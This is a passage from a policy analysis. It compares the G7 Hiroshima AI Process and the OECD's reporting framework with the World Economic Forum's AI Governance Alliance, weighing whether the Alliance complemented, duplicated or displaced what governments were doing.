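In their communiqué, the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and to hold discussions by the end of the year. The ministers were to cooperate with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group with its own panels of experts. Suggested topics included copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use of the technology. The leaders accepted that policy instruments might differ between members, so they weren't planning a common law.

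The work began with a questionnaire to the G7 governments, whose answers appear in the OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. On 7 September 2023 the G7 digital ministers endorsed this report and promised to write guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. They listed ten things the principles might cover, such as taking safety measures before releasing a model, reporting publicly on what it can and can't do, and using watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the finished principles and code and called on developers to commit to the code, which is voluntary.

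The G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the code, because a voluntary code is of limited use if nobody can see who follows it. This led to a reporting framework, launched on 7 February 2025. Organisations answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers under their names. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD does not verify the answers before publishing them, so a company can give a flattering account of itself, but outsiders can compare that account with other companies' accounts or with what the company later does.

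The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy the applications, and it is simpler for small firms to complete. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic were not on the list, although both had pledged to take part in the first round. The framework is reaching more organisations, but this doesn't mean it is producing better information about the most capable models.

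The process has less political weight than it had in 2023. The G7 digital ministers commended the revised framework on 29 May 2026, but the leaders' texts from their June meeting at Évian in France did not mention the process (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). It continues mainly as a reporting scheme that the OECD runs with the ministers' support.

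### Whether governments could keep up

The Hiroshima AI Process was about a month old when Jurgens wrote and had not published any principles, so he could only predict that it would not be enough. It also didn't really fit his description of initiatives that had "put forward proposals".

The timing did not help his argument. The G7 finished its code a little over five months after its leaders' mandate, while the Alliance published its first papers seven months after its launch. Governments could also move quickly. The European Parliament had voted on the AI Act the day before the launch, and China issued binding rules on generative AI services a month after it.

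The strongest defence of the Alliance's claim is that writing a code is easier than putting it into practice. Developers could not report on their use of the G7's code until February 2025, 21 months after the mandate, and models had changed a great deal in that time. The code still has no penalties. This is a fair criticism of the G7, but it doesn't show that the Alliance made up for these weaknesses. The Alliance's papers have no penalties either, and it did not set up a public reporting scheme for its members.

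### Whether governments lacked contact with companies

Governments were already talking to AI companies. In the Hiroshima communiqué, the leaders promised to "work with technology companies and other relevant stakeholders" on responsible innovation. The ministers planned in September to seek the views of industry, academia and civil society, and in October the leaders told them to consult beyond the G7, including in developing countries. The OECD later developed its reporting framework with input from leading AI companies and tested it with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. (CADE is a project that helps civil society groups take part in digital policy.)

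This suggests Jurgens was right about the value of collaboration. But it weakens his case for the Alliance, because governments were arranging the collaboration themselves.

Jurgens could answer that collaboration differs from consultation, in which a government chooses the question, listens to the replies and writes the text. In the Alliance's working groups, officials and company staff commented on the same drafts over several months, which may well be a better way to find out where they misunderstand each other.

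G7 leaders also rarely met business representatives formally, which left a gap at the highest level. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) notes that the Évian summit was only the second in the G7's 52-year history at which leaders met business representatives in a formal session. The first was at Deauville in 2011, with internet executives. According to the G7 Research Group (2026) at the University of Toronto, the companies at Évian included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a G7 text from the same summit, the leaders also asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks and opportunities further, in coordination with technology companies among others.

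In 2023, the heads of AI companies had no regular way to address the G7 leaders together, and it is unclear whether the Alliance gave them one. Its steering committee included ministers but no heads of government, and the Forum already brought presidents and chief executives together at Davos every January.

### Why the Forum

Jurgens based the case for the Forum itself on its long experience of multistakeholder work, which the launch release had also cited. This experience is a real qualification, but there were other candidates. The OECD had adopted principles for AI in 2019 and kept a public database of over 1,000 AI policy initiatives, to which the Forum later referred its own readers. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016, already brought developers together with academics and civil society groups.

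The Forum's best argument for this claim is that it could attract people whom the other bodies could not. The Partnership on AI is not a body of governments. The three ministers on the Alliance's steering committee all came from countries outside both the G7 and the OECD, and they sat with a Chinese academic and executives from American technology companies. Few, if any, other standing bodies on AI appear to have had this mix in 2023.

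The Forum also had a good argument for why the mix mattered. The governance group's paper, *Generative AI Governance* (2024), cited a study of 193 countries in which 114 had no national AI strategy, almost all of them in the Global South. China, the EU and North America accounted for 46% of AI policy and governance frameworks, and Africa for 2.4%. The G7 promised to consult other countries, but its seven rich democracies can't represent them.

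This is probably the strongest part of the case for the Alliance, but three ministers can't represent those countries either. Two of the three came from Rwanda and Singapore, which appear in the paper as examples of countries already developing AI policies. The governments that most needed outside help had no strategy and little money for regulators, and they were much less likely to have a minister on the committee.

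### Complementing, duplicating and displacing

Even if every step of Jurgens's argument is right, it shows only that the Alliance could have been useful to governments. What it actually did for them is a separate question, with at least three possible answers:

- The Alliance complemented governments if it gave them something they lacked and they used it. Good evidence would be a G7, OECD or UN document that cites an Alliance paper, or a minister who credits the Alliance with a change in policy. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, has evidence of this kind. In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers thanked it by name for helping with their document on AI openness.
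- The Alliance duplicated governments' work if it covered the same ground for the same readers and nobody needed a second version. The signs would be similar recommendations, companies answering the same questions twice and no officials who relied on the Alliance's version.
- The Alliance displaced governments if people treated it as a substitute for a public process. A regulator might drop a planned rule because the Alliance had published guidance, or a company might refuse to report to the OECD because it already belonged to the Alliance.

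There is no sign that the Alliance displaced the G7 or national governments. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce all sat on its steering committee in January 2024, and all four later pledged to report to the OECD. The EU later passed the AI Act. It is much harder to tell whether the Alliance complemented governments or duplicated their work.

#### The November 2023 summit

The more than 200 people at the Alliance's AI Governance Summit in San Francisco called for "a robust international AI governance framework", according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). They also discussed common standards, the risks and benefits of open-source models, how poorer countries could get access to data and computing power, and regulations that could adapt to new technology.

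The Forum published its call for a framework on 17 November, 18 days after the G7 leaders welcomed their code of conduct and about two weeks after governments signed a declaration on AI risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The press release mentioned neither the code nor the summit. If the participants thought that the code was too weak, or that it should apply outside the G7, an explanation would have been useful. They may have given one at the meeting, since a press release leaves out most of what is said. But the published call gave governments very little they could use, because the Forum did not specify who should write the framework, whether it should be binding or how it would relate to the G7's.

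#### The January 2024 paper

The governance paper is much more detailed. In it the Forum sorted national approaches into four types, with the warning that most countries would combine them:

| Approach | How it works | The Forum's example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Obligations depend on how much harm a system could do | The EU's AI Act |
| Rules-based | Detailed requirements for AI systems | China's measures on generative AI |
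| Principles-based | General principles, which organisations interpret | Canada's voluntary code |
| Outcomes-based | Measurable results, with the method left open | Japan's governance guidelines |

The Forum's main worry was that these approaches would split the world into separate regulatory zones, with "prohibitive complexity and compliance costs". It wanted "jurisdictional interoperability", meaning that an organisation could operate under several countries' rules without starting again in each one. It recommended coordination between countries, compatible technical standards and flexible tools such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision. This would help companies that sell in many countries, and could help small governments, which could borrow from compatible rules. However, interoperability doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, since two countries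 can have compatible rules that are both too weak.

Much of this was familiar to the G7, whose leaders had stressed interoperability between AI governance frameworks in May 2023. The Forum's attention to poorer countries was a more distinctive contribution.

In a paper, the Forum listed intergovernmental work at the Council of Europe, the OECD, the African Union, the G7 and elsewhere, then wrote that the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI and the Alliance were "playing a critical role in coordinating multistakeholder dialogue". No outside source in the paper supports this description of the Forum's own project. The claim is also fairly modest, since coordinating a dialogue need not affect what governments decide.

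The Alliance has produced no international result comparable to those of the UN's advisory body on AI. That body began work in October 2023, with members serving in a personal capacity, according to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, and the UN has since created both.

The Forum also wrote, mistakenly, that G7 leaders "published a report" on the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. The paper's endnote cites the OECD's report on the questionnaire, which the OECD compiled in July and August, according to the G7 ministers. In May the leaders had only asked for a stocktaking. The Forum probably misread the OECD's abstract, which begins with what the leaders did in May and uses almost the same wording as the paper about helping to guide discussions on "common policy priorities". The error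 is small, but in a paper about international coordination it makes the G7 look faster than it was and leaves the OECD's role to an endnote.

#### Whether governments used the Alliance's work

The G7 and the OECD do not mention the Forum or the Alliance in any of these documents:

- the G7 digital ministers' statement of 7 September 2023
- the G7 leaders' statement of 30 October 2023
- the G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026
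- the OECD's announcement of version 2.0 of the reporting framework, also of 29 May 2026

The UN's abstract of the results of its 2026 dialogue on AI does not mention them either, but it is only a few paragraphs long.

The two statements from 2023 are weak evidence, because the Alliance had not yet published anything and the ministers could have cited only the Presidio Recommendations. The declaration of May 2026 is a better test, because the Alliance had been publishing papers for more than two years by then. The ministers thanked the OECD, the Open Source Initiative and several advisory groups, including one for business.

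The Alliance may have influenced the G7's work without being cited. Its governance group included officials from several G7 governments, among them Italy, which held the G7 presidency in 2024, when the OECD was developing the reporting framework. These officials could easily have taken an idea from one meeting to the other. But this is only a possibility, and a claim to complement governments needs firmer evidence.

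The Alliance drew on governments' work. In the glossary to its January 2024 series, the World Economic Forum cited the OECD for its definition of an AI system and the OECD's G7 report for its definition of generative AI. These documents contain no evidence that the G7 or the OECD used the Alliance's work.

### Intergovernmental bodies in 2026

Governments have since built several forums of their own. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*), and will hold the second in New York on 3–4 May 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). Also in July 2026, 29 countries including China, Russia and Brazil signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in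 Shanghai (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The UN's telecommunications agency now has a commission of about 44 members that brings together heads of state, chief executives and other senior company figures, including Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to Tanner and colleagues. The UN dialogue's co-chairs concluded that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", much as Jurgens wrote in 2023, but they proposed the UN as the place to work together.
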